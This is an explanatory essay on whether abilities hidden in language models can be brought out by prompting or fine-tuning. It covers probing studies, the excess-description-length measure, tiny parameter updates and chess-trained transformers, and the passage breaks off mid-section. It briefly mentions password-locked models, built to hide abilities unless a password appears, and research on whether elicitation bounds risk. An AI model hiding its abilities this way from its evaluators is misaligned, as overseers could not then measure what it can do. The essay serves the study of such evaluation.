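# Can abilities hidden inside a text predictor be brought out by prompting or fine-tuning?

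## What might a text predictor be able to do that its output does not show?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. Most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, which adjusts the network's weights to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next in a very large body of existing text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

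Pretraining lowers the model's average log loss over all tokens. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log p. Measured in bits, the loss is 1 for a token the model gave even odds, 6.6 for a token it gave a 1 in 100 chance, and 0 for a token it was certain of. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token really follows such a context, so both overconfidence and ignorance raise it. The loss doesn't measure whether a statement is true. If most people who begin a sentence about the Great Wall of China go on to claim, falsely, that it is visible from the Moon, a good predictor gives that claim a high probability.

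The user reads a sample from these probabilities. Software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A continuation with a probability of 5% turns up about once in twenty draws, and never if the software always takes the most likely token. The network also computes much that never becomes a token probability. It passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer, and only the last step converts them into probabilities for the next token.

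There are several ways to change a model's output. Prompting means choosing the text that the model continues, without changing its weights. Fine-tuning resumes training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Any of these methods may elicit an ability, which means getting the model to use one it already has. Fine-tuning and RL may also teach the model something it lacked, and distinguishing teaching from elicitation requires a separate measurement. A latent capability is an ability that the model's default output does not show, even though the model already has most of what it needs for it. Whether base models have such capabilities depends first on what abilities text prediction requires.

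### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that training on human writing does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it. His clearest example is a web page that lists hashes beside the texts they came from. A hash function scrambles a text into a short string of characters. Computing a hash is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the hash if the function is a good one. The person who made the page picked a text, computed its hash and wrote the hash down first. A model that reads from left to right sees the hash before the text, so it has to reverse the function to predict the text. Similarly, if a page lists the product of two large primes before the primes themselves, the model has to factor a number that the writer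 got by multiplying.

Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write, though to a lesser degree. The writer of a scientific paper's results section only had to observe what happened in the experiment, while a predictor has to infer it. Making a mistake takes no skill, but a predictor that gives that exact mistake a high probability has to have worked out which mistakes the writer makes. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress playing an error-prone character. If she correctly guesses the character's errors and performs them, her performance is full of errors, though she may make none herself. A newsletter essay from July 2026, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, retells an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors facing an unknown disease can record that a bat farmer arrived with a cough and later ran a fever without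 having any theory of the disease. To fill in "fever" reliably for one patient after another, a predictor eventually needs such a theory.

Some experimental evidence suggests that predicting text and writing it are separate skills. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) describes a game in which 60 people guessed the next token of a text, saw the correct one, then guessed the one after. Because people can't state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, the experimenters counted how often each player's single guess was right. Every model they tried beat the human players, including those who had practised for more than an hour. The smallest model, GPT-Neo-125M, wrote far worse prose than the players could, so it evidently predicted better than they did without most of the abilities that people use when they write.

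Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, raised an objection to Yudkowsky's post that is close to this point about the gap between the score and the ability. Kulveit agreed that training on human text sets no ceiling at human level, but he thought the argument from the difficulty of the task was unsound. A human brain also works, in part, to predict its sensory input. Doing that perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood, and people don't reach that level. Any real predictor has limited computation and uses it where it lowers prediction error most. Modeling a stranger's random slips in detail would take a lot of computation and barely lower that error. Systematic mistakes can often be predicted with the least computation by running something like the process that produced them, and a model that does so is closer to an imitator than the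 actress is.

In an analogy from the discussion of the post, rock-paper-scissors players see each other's moves in advance, but under strong encryption. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is harder than proving the hardest theorems. But a program that wins a third of its games is doing no better than chance and has learned nothing of interest.

One later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post objected that it proves only that the training task is prediction, but then draws a bolder conclusion about what the trained model is. A defender replied that the argument requires only that further improvement still lowers the loss once a model reaches human ability, so training keeps pushing it to improve. Both seem right. The post establishes that training rewards improvement beyond human ability but, as Kulveit's reply shows, this doesn't establish that a model will acquire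 that ability. The first reviewer added that the question was becoming academic because developers now train models on much besides human text. It is less academic for elicitation, because this later training starts from a base model and can draw on whatever that model learned in pretraining.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) formalize the dispute. They define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data, excluding whatever remains random to that observer. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. An observer with unlimited computation would simply run the rules, but a limited one predicts better by learning the moving shapes that arise on the grid and how they interact, even though these shapes are not part of the rules. A predictor can therefore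 learn more structure than the process behind its data contains. A strong pseudorandom generator is also a short program, but without its secret seed, no observer with feasible computation can predict its next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Hash lists are much more like the generator's output than like the Game of Life. A predictor that could invert the hashes would predict the lists better, but training has no such ability to reinforce.

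### In order to predict a person, or via predicting one

In response to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, asked whether a capable base model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would write, or by means of that prediction.

Upstream cognition is the thinking a model does in order to predict, and it takes place inside the network before the token appears. A model might infer from a few lines that the writer is a nurse at the end of a shift and adjust its probabilities accordingly, without writing anything about nurses. Downstream cognition takes place in the text. The model writes a step that a person would write, reads it back as context and writes the next one. If the steps are sound, the conclusion is right for the same reason it would be if a person had taken them.

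Christiano proposed testing two ways of using a model to forecast how a news story turns out. In the first, the model reads the opening and predicts the outcome directly. In the second, it predicts what a person would write while reasoning step by step about what will happen next, and the forecast is the conclusion of that reasoning. To the extent that the second method forecasts better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from predicting people. Christiano expected a mixed result, because the direct forecast can draw on tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, while written steps do better in other respects. He thought that imitating human steps was the most useful way to apply models to most economically relevant work. A model near the limit of perfect prediction would have almost no use for imitating them, but he expected AI to transform society well before that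 limit, so the question has to be settled by experiment.

His test has a confound. Each written token takes another pass through the network, so a model that writes out its steps also gets more computation. If it does better with written reasoning, the human content of the steps may not be the cause.

Downstream cognition is already text, so a prompt that asks for worked steps will bring it out. Its quality depends heavily on the steps that people have written down. Upstream cognition could exceed anything a writer can do, but it affects the output only by shifting probability from one token to another. Asking the base model to state it outright may also fail, because the model will continue with whatever a person would have written in reply.

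### A wrong answer from a model that has the right one

A small calculation shows how output can hide knowledge. Take a question with one right answer and one popular wrong answer. Of the authors who write about it, 75% are novices, who give the wrong answer 90% of the time. The other 25% are experts, who are always right. With no clue about who is writing, a perfect predictor gives the wrong answer a probability of

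0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.675.

Sampled text will therefore contain the wrong answer about two times in three. Always taking the most likely token gives the wrong answer every time, and a majority vote over many samples gives it nearly every time. A tester who looked only at these outputs would conclude that the model does not know the right answer. But the model must have learned which answer experts give in order to predict them. Pretraining does not tend to correct the output either, because a model that put 99% on the right answer here would have an average loss of 4.5 bits, against 0.91 bits for the model that puts 67.5% on the wrong one.

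If the context instead suggests a specialist textbook, so that the author is an expert with 90% probability, the chance of the wrong answer falls to 0.10 × 0.90, or 9%. The prompt has changed which author the model is predicting, and therefore the answer, without changing any of the network's weights. An earlier passage by the same author can have a similar effect. Suppose the passage answers a comparable question correctly, which experts always do and novices do one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the author is an expert rises from 25% to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.075), about 77%, and the chance of a wrong answer to the next question drops to 21%.

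The same arithmetic shows the limits of prompting. A line in the prompt that merely claims expertise helps only to the extent that such claims accompanied correct answers in the training text. If the line raises the probability that the author is an expert to 50%, the wrong answer still has a probability of 45%. If every author in the training text had been a novice of this kind, no choice of author could produce the right answer more than one time in ten.

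A wrong or missing answer may therefore have quite different causes. The ability may be one that some authors display, like the experts' answer here. Eliciting it then means getting the model to predict those authors, or many authors at their best, combined. Models trained on human chess games provide a well-measured test of how far this can go.

The ability may also be one that no author displays but that the model uses to predict. For example, a good predictor has to carry something equivalent to the 77% figure, but authors do not state the odds that they are experts. No author's text would contain the estimate, so getting it out of the model requires more than selecting an author to imitate. Kulveit suspected that existing models contain both methods already implicit in human text and methods that training found independently because they help to predict that text.

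The remaining possibility is that training never produced the ability, even though perfect prediction would require it. Inverting a hash is one example, and presumably so are many more ordinary skills that a larger model might acquire but a smaller one did not. In these cases there is no hidden ability to elicit, and any method that appears to succeed has taught the model something new.

### Tracking a hidden process

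If an ability helps with prediction but doesn't appear in anyone's text, evidence for it has to come from inside the network. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers built the hidden process that generated the training data, so they knew exactly what a perfect predictor would have to track.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses hidden Markov models, which are simple machines with a few internal states that emit a token each time they move from one state to another. An observer sees only the tokens. One machine in the paper emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know where in the cycle the machine is, and gives 0 and 1 equal odds. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the next token will be a random bit and the one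 after it will be 0. The observer still gives 0 and 1 equal odds for the next token, despite having learned the machine's position.

The observer's probabilities over the hidden states form what the researchers call a belief state. Write it as a row of numbers η, and let T(x) be the table whose entries give the probability that the machine, in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. After token x the new belief state is

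η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1),

where 1 is a column of ones, so that the division makes the probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and the estimate that an author is an expert follows the same rule with two hidden states that never change. It also gives one precise sense in which prediction can take more than generation. A process called Mess3 has three hidden states, but the belief states that an observer passes through form an intricate fractal inside a triangle.

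Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only on tokens from Mess3. They then fitted a probe, a linear regression from the network's activations to the correct belief states. The fractal appeared in a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional activations. It formed gradually over training, and a probe fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fractal collapsed towards a single point, which makes it unlikely that the regression had imposed the shape.

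A second process in the paper is more relevant to hidden abilities, because many of its 36 belief states imply the same forecast for the next token. A network that kept only what it needed for its immediate output would merge those states. The trained network kept them distinct because the distinctions help to predict later tokens. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched distances between the next-token forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The probe recovered the belief states only from all layers taken together and could not find them in the final layer, where the distinctions had already been lost.

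The networks were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens to learn, and a probe can show that information is present but not that the network uses it. Later work partly addresses both limits. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. Tracking the processes separately takes 10 dimensions, compared with 242 for tracking them jointly. The network's activations settled at about 10, with a separate subspace for each process. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on the joint behaviour of pairs of simple simulated agents that respond to each other. The transformer tracked each agent's hidden state separately. When the researchers replaced its estimate for one agent with an estimate from another sequence,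 its forecasts moved about 98% of the way to what the new estimate implied, though the intervention worked less well for some other processes.

Natural language is harder to test, because nobody can write down its hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore added a known one. While a language model wrote ordinary prose, an intervention on its activations nudged it in one of eight directions, and the active direction drifted around a ring. A second, small model was trained from scratch on this prose. A probe on its activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the full set-up. The fit to the ideal observer's belief state was only moderate, with an R² of 0.49, and a control model whose training text had the same eight directions without the ring reached 0.41. Most of the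 fit therefore comes from recognising the directions, and only a small part from knowing how they follow one another.

Full-sized models show the effect without special training. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed and therefore unlikely to be in the pretraining data. Probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief state in the activations with a different one moved the forecasts towards what the new state implied, while a random replacement did not.

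For most combinations of model and process, a simple decoder attached to the intermediate layers made better forecasts than the model's own output. The output forecasts of Qwen3.5-9B, the largest of the six models, were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues take the decoder results to mean that the output reflects the available information imperfectly. But they fitted the decoders to the true probabilities, so part of the improvement may come from what the decoders learned. They also chose processes with low randomness, and they could not determine whether the additional information in the belief states affects forecasts beyond the current token.

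## When has training brought out an ability, and when has it taught one?

Suppose two base models each answer half of a set of yes/no chemistry questions correctly. One learned the chemistry in pretraining but imitates authors who answer carelessly, while the other never learned it. Fine-tuning on a thousand answered questions might raise both to 95%. Their scores would match before and after training, even though training taught the second model far more. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) proposes a way to measure that difference in bits. Earlier attempts to define what a model can do show why such a measure is needed.

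### Having an ability without showing it

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives a working definition of capability in an appendix on misalignment. A model is capable of a task X if it has the capacity, even a latent one, to perform X. Either of two findings would be enough to show this. The first is that someone can get the model to do X by prompting, by fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, by editing the network directly, or by some other technique that draws on abilities already in the model. The second is that the model is capable of another task, Y, that it could perform only by doing X.

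The researchers needed the definition to distinguish a model that can't write good code from one that can but doesn't. They gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples, which were correct in one condition and subtly buggy in another. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was larger for larger models. Telling it to write correct code regardless of earlier bugs helped only a little. The same weights produced better code after correct examples, so the bad code did not reflect a lack of ability. The researchers thought it unlikely that the buggy examples were so unusual that they confused the model, because the public code it had trained on contains many such bugs.

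Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so any ability it brings out must already have been there. Fine-tuning is harder to judge. The definition requires a technique to draw on existing abilities and not add new ones, but with fine-tuning, that is the question. Requiring the amount of data to be small relative to pretraining doesn't help much either. Pretraining sets can run to trillions of tokens, so a fine-tuning set could contain an entire course on a new subject and still be tiny by comparison.

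The condition about task Y has a different weakness. If a network can predict a text only by working out the author's mood, the definition counts it as capable of working out moods, even though it may still be unable to put the mood into words, as with other upstream cognition. Applying the condition also requires knowing that Y cannot be done without X, which researchers can prove for simple hidden Markov models but not for ordinary prose.

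Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapted the conditional analysis of human abilities to models. Roughly, a model has the capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. This explains why Codex's buggy code doesn't count against its ability, just as a sleeping pianist can still play the piano. But it is unclear what trying means for a base model, which only continues text, so a prompt or some fine-tuning has to stand in for it. Philosophers have also long objected that a person may be unable to try. Someone with a phobia could touch a spider if she tried, but she can't bring herself to try. The equivalent problem for a model is to say how much of its fine-tuning made it try and how much made it able to succeed.

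"Reliably" also has to be defined numerically. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a task as within a model's capability if the probability that a sampled answer is correct is above a set threshold, and as out of reach if that probability is practically zero. On tasks between the two, the model succeeds occasionally, possibly by luck.

The choice of threshold can greatly affect a model's score. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports tests using several phrasings of each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Scores were lowest when models had to answer every phrasing correctly to get credit for a question, and highest when one correct answer was enough. The score on the original wording fell between these, close to the average over all phrasings. The gap between the lowest and highest scores was widest for models of middling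 accuracy.

The paper interprets the highest score as latent knowledge, but some of it may be luck. A model that guessed at random among four options each time would get 94% of questions right at least once in ten phrasings. Luck can also inflate scores when researchers credit a model with solving any problem it gets right in at least one of many samples, as they do in the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds.

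### Measuring what training supplied

Donoway and colleagues begin with a way to send labels as a message. Alice has 1,000 yes/no questions and their answers, and Bob has only the questions. They start with identical copies of a model and have agreed exactly how to train it. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's current probabilities, so the number of bits she sends equals the model's loss on that answer. Bob decodes it with his copy. Both then train their copies on the answer, which keeps the copies identical, and Alice sends the next one.

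This procedure is called prequential coding, short for predictive sequential coding. The total message length is the sum of the model's losses on the answers, each measured just before the model trains on that answer. By the end, Bob has the trained model, although Alice never sent him any of its weights.

Only part of the message has improved the model, because some of each answer may remain unpredictable even after training. The final model's loss on new questions from the same source, its test loss, shows how much. Subtracting the test loss once for every answer leaves the excess description length, or EDL:

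EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L_test),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before training on it, and L_test is the final test loss. Donoway and colleagues interpret EDL as the amount of generally useful information that the model absorbed from the training labels. On a graph of the loss during the first pass through the data, it is the area between the curve and its final level.

Suppose the loss on the 1,000 yes/no answers starts at 1 bit per answer, as for a coin toss, and ends at 0.1 bits, where the model gives the right answer a probability of about 93%. The table compares two ways the loss could fall by this amount with two cases in which it never changes.

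| Loss during training | Length of message | 1,000 × final loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit for five examples, then 0.1 | 104.5 bits | 100 bits | 4.5 bits |
| Even fall from 1 to 0.1 over all 1,000 | about 550 bits | 100 bits | about 450 bits |
| 1 bit throughout, because the answers are random | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 bits throughout, because the model already answers well | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits |

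The two models that improve have the same starting score and the same final score, but one absorbed a hundred times as much information as the other. A model that improves this much after absorbing only 4.5 bits must already have had nearly everything it needed. A low EDL is evidence of elicitation only when performance has also improved, because EDL is zero both for a model that learned nothing and for one that had nothing left to learn.

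EDL also depends on the training method. If a lower learning rate made the fast learner take fifty examples to improve instead of five, its EDL would rise to 45 bits, even though the model started with the same knowledge. Donoway and colleagues accept this dependence because training methods differ in how efficiently they use data, but comparisons therefore have to hold the method fixed. EDL can even be negative if training continues until the model gets worse on new questions. An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the given type could achieve, which is usually unknown. EDL instead subtracts the loss the model actually reached, so researchers can calculate it from ordinary training records and a test set.

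How EDL changes as the training set grows is also evidence of whether training elicited an ability or taught it. In elicitation, nearly all the absorbed information comes from the first few examples. The fast learner absorbs 0.9 bits per example over its first five examples, but only 0.0045 per example over the full thousand. Teaching can show the opposite pattern at first.

Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a task made up of K separate facts, each of which the model learns from a single example. Early examples cover so few of the facts that the model still fails on most test questions. If knowing a fact lowers the loss on its questions by Δ, the expected EDL per example after n examples is approximately

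(Δ/u) × [1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)], where u = n/K.

This rises to a peak of about 0.3Δ when n is about 1.79K, then falls. With 100 facts, the peak comes at around 179 examples. The formula describes an idealized learner, and Donoway and colleagues do not claim that neural networks follow it exactly.

Learning the answer format can obscure the pattern. A model may be able to produce an answer before it has learned to put it after the words "The answer is", as the test requires. Learning to do so causes a rapid early improvement unrelated to the ability, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the tokens of the answer itself. A rule that saves a full bit on 1% of questions lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits per question, so a low total can also hide a newly taught skill that matters a great deal in the few cases where it applies.

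A small amount of data can be enough for elicitation because it may only have to select among things the model can already do. In an example from the paper, "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies to "What is 2 + 2?" One solved example shows the model which kind of reply to give to every later question.

A single yes/no answer can supply more than one bit. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and only one of them gives "yes" to a certain question. The model then gives "yes" a probability of one in eight, so a "yes" supplies 3 bits and identifies the rule. Donoway and colleagues cap the contribution of one yes/no answer at 1 bit, which is correct on average but not for a surprising answer like this one.

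Their accounting leaves out anything the model learns from the questions, since Bob has those from the start. An experiment with base models suggests that this omission can matter. According to *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, an Alignment Forum post, prompts containing a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labelled ones. The labels contained no information about the right answers, but the examples still showed the model what the task looked like. An improvement that needs no correct answers is a very clear case of elicitation, but EDL is not designed to measure it because it counts only information from labels.

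### Improvements from very few parameters

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026), the experimental companion to this framework, reports fine-tuning experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. Randomly shuffling the labels reduced EDL to nearly zero, as expected if EDL measures structure in the data rather than the effort of training.

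To test whether prior knowledge causes the difference, the researchers kept the task the same and changed what the model knew, because an easy task and a hard one might differ in other ways. They first taught the model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then measured how much information it needed for the target task. That amount dropped by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and EDL per example fell from the start instead of rising at first. This is the best evidence that EDL detects whether an ability is latent.

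Donoway and colleagues also measured how much information a small set of trainable parameters can absorb before training only those parameters works noticeably worse than full fine-tuning. The limit was around 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching. At these rates, 10 bits of elicitation would need between 100 and 1,000 parameters, while 10,000 bits of teaching would need up to 10,000. They have no theory that predicts these limits.

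*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) describes experiments that trained a small, randomly chosen set of a model's parameters and left the rest fixed. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Performance rose with the number of trained parameters along an S-shaped logistic curve across several model families, sizes and types of task. Fewer parameters might be enough if they were chosen better, so these counts are upper limits. Because the parameters were chosen at random, the improvement can't have depended on finding a few special ones.

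Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method they call TinyLoRA. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and adds a simple trainable correction to each weight matrix. Even the smallest LoRA update to Llama3-8B has about 3 million parameters. TinyLoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ,

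where U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W itself and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, and many layers can share them. The smallest possible update is a single number.

The main test used GSM8K, which has 7,500 school-level math word problems for training and separate problems for evaluation. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and a program rewarded those with the correct final answer. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes), and to 95% with 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

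The starting score of 76% is questionable, because the paper also reports a baseline from another group's evaluation in which the same untrained model scored 88.2%. The 12-point difference presumably comes from the prompt or the way the answers were checked, so part of the improvement on GSM8K may also be a matter of format. The results on harder problems are more convincing because the gains are larger. The table gives average scores on six math benchmarks after reinforcement learning, and the share of full fine-tuning's improvement that each small update achieved.

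| Model | Before training | Parameters trained | After training | Share of full improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 252 | 45.0 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 196 | 43.7 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 392 | 52.8 | 70% |

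Tiny updates worked less well on smaller models, and less well on Llama models than on Qwen models of similar size. Qwen needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved when fewer than five were trained. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would be a rather uninteresting reason for its ability to be latent. They tested only mathematics. They also describe their models as instruction-tuned, meaning developers had already trained them to follow requests, so the results don't show that 13 parameters would be enough for a base model.

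Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed their style, for example by making them write longer solutions. They argue that supervised training failed because a worked solution contains many details besides the method, such as the wording, and nothing marks which ones matter. The model has to learn them all, and 13 parameters can't hold that much. A reward provides at most one bit of information per solution, but that bit concerns only whether the answer was right.

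The size of an update does limit what training can have added. Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each come to 208 bits, far too few to store the answers to 7,500 problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned this observation into a guarantee. If an update compresses to C bits and the model trained on m problems, its accuracy on new problems will, with high probability, be no lower than its training accuracy minus roughly

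√(C ln 2 / 2m),

leaving out some smaller terms. For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, this comes to about 10 percentage points. For 3 million parameters at 16 bits each, the formula gives a number far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Zhu and colleagues applied the full version to mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below what the fine-tuned models actually achieved, and 9–51% above the accuracy of the models before training.

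This rules out memorization, but a small update can still contain something new. The quadratic formula fits in fewer than 26 characters, yet a student who knows algebra but has never seen it learns something new from it and can then solve every quadratic equation. The ability was latent in the sense used here, because the student already had most of what the task required, but the student still had to learn the formula.

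### A small update can be hard to find

The input that unlocks an ability can be short and still be practically impossible to guess. Suppose a program contains an excellent chess engine encrypted with a 128-bit key. Anyone who has the key can make the program play well by supplying 16 bytes, fewer than the 26 in the update that Morris and colleagues trained. Someone without it would need about 10³⁸ guesses on average, and a nearly correct key would work no better than a random one. Researchers have also deliberately locked abilities inside language models. The models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) perform well only if the prompt contains a password.

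The 26-byte update has about 4 × 10⁶² possible settings, so nobody could find a good one by trying them in turn. Training found one because partial improvements earned more reward, so the rewards indicated how to adjust the parameters. It still took far more than 26 bytes of feedback. On GSM8K, the model wrote four solutions to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, or 90,000 solutions of up to 4,096 tokens each. Their rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits, over 400 times the size of the update. For each size of update, Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates with three random seeds, which took 21 runs and nearly 1.9 million solutions.

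EDL also leaves out much of this work. It measures the information in the labels from one training run, but not the computation, the runs with other settings, or the search for a good set of examples. Even if one example is enough to elicit an ability, somebody may have had to search through many to find it. Once someone has published a 26-byte update, anyone with the same starting model can install it with almost no effort, without repeating the work that produced it.

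Ordinary training can miss a good solution even when that solution has a short description. Shaw et al. (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a training objective that favours networks with short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective correctly favoured a simple solution that generalized well, but standard training methods failed to reach it from random starting weights. A pretrained model starts from a much better position, so this result doesn't show that latent abilities are usually hard to find.

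Zhu and colleagues' guarantee depends on the size of the final update, not on how they found it, so they could use a large update for the search. They first trained a teacher model with reinforcement learning and an ordinary LoRA update. A second copy, restricted to a tiny TinyLoRA update, then wrote its own solutions while the teacher gave feedback on every token. In the mathematics experiments, this earned 10% more reward on average than applying reinforcement learning directly to the tiny update for the same number of steps. The final models kept 84–97% of the teachers' performance, and their updates compressed to about one fifteen-thousandth of the size on average. There were therefore better tiny updates than direct reinforcement learning had found, but finding them also required training a teacher.

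Fine-tuning can also miss an ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* considers that a model could learn too slowly from the available examples, or that training could fail to find the weights that would display the ability. Needing a large update is therefore much weaker evidence that training taught an ability than a successful small update is that training brought one out. Morris and colleagues could bring out an ability by updating 13 parameters, but with supervised training they needed an update 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same accuracy. Had they tried only supervised training, the ability would have looked like one that the model had to learn.

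## Can a model trained to predict human chess moves be made to play better than those humans?

Chess suits this question because playing strength has an independent measure. A player's Elo rating comes from results against other rated players, and someone rated d points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw worth half a point. That gives 0.76 for a lead of 200 points and 0.95 for a lead of 500. Researchers can therefore train a model only on games by players below some rating, let it play, and compare its own rating with the limit.

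The training text is also simple. A game record lists the moves in order, as in "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", but doesn't describe the board, or how good the players are unless someone adds that. A predictor has to infer both, because the legal moves depend on where the pieces are, and the player's choice among them depends partly on skill.

### The board and the players

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small transformers, with 25 and 50 million parameters, only to predict the next character in the records of 16 million games from Lichess, an online chess server. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, which has a rating of roughly 1300. All 100 games in a random sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model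 was not repeating memorized games.

Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square of the board to predict the square's contents from the model's activations. On new games the probes were correct 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network. To check that the model uses this information, he subtracted the direction representing one piece from the activations, which deleted the piece from the internal board but left the game record unchanged. The share of the model's moves that were legal on the altered board rose from 41% to 92%.

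Another probe classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network, though excluding players between those ratings made the task easier. When the probe estimated ratings directly, it was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for the untrained network, so the evidence that the model distinguishes players with similar ratings is weaker.

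Karvonen then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and added the difference to the model's activations while it played. The table shows the model's score against Stockfish's lowest level over 5,000 games, some from the normal starting position and some after 20 random moves.

| Model and start | Unchanged | Skill direction added | Skill direction subtracted |
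|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The games with random starts are a clear case of a latent capability. The skill probe classified 99.4% of them as the work of weak players, which is reasonable because strong players rarely produce such positions. The model apparently went on to predict weak moves, and the added direction made it predict stronger ones. These are the best results among the settings Karvonen tried, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works, but picking the best settings can't explain a rise as large as 16.7% to 43.2%.

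The gain was small when games began from the normal starting position. Karvonen suggests this is because the average game in the training data was at a rating of 1690, already above what the model could manage. Steering the model towards stronger players can't help much if it can't play like them. Nothing in the experiment made the model play better than the players in its data.

### Taking the most likely move

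Steering changes the model's probabilities, while temperature changes how software picks a move from them. Sampling at temperature T replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes, and as T approaches zero, the chance of picking the most likely move approaches 100%. If three moves have probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%, a temperature of 0.5 turns these into 57%, 25% and 18%, and a temperature of 0.1 gives the leading move 98%.

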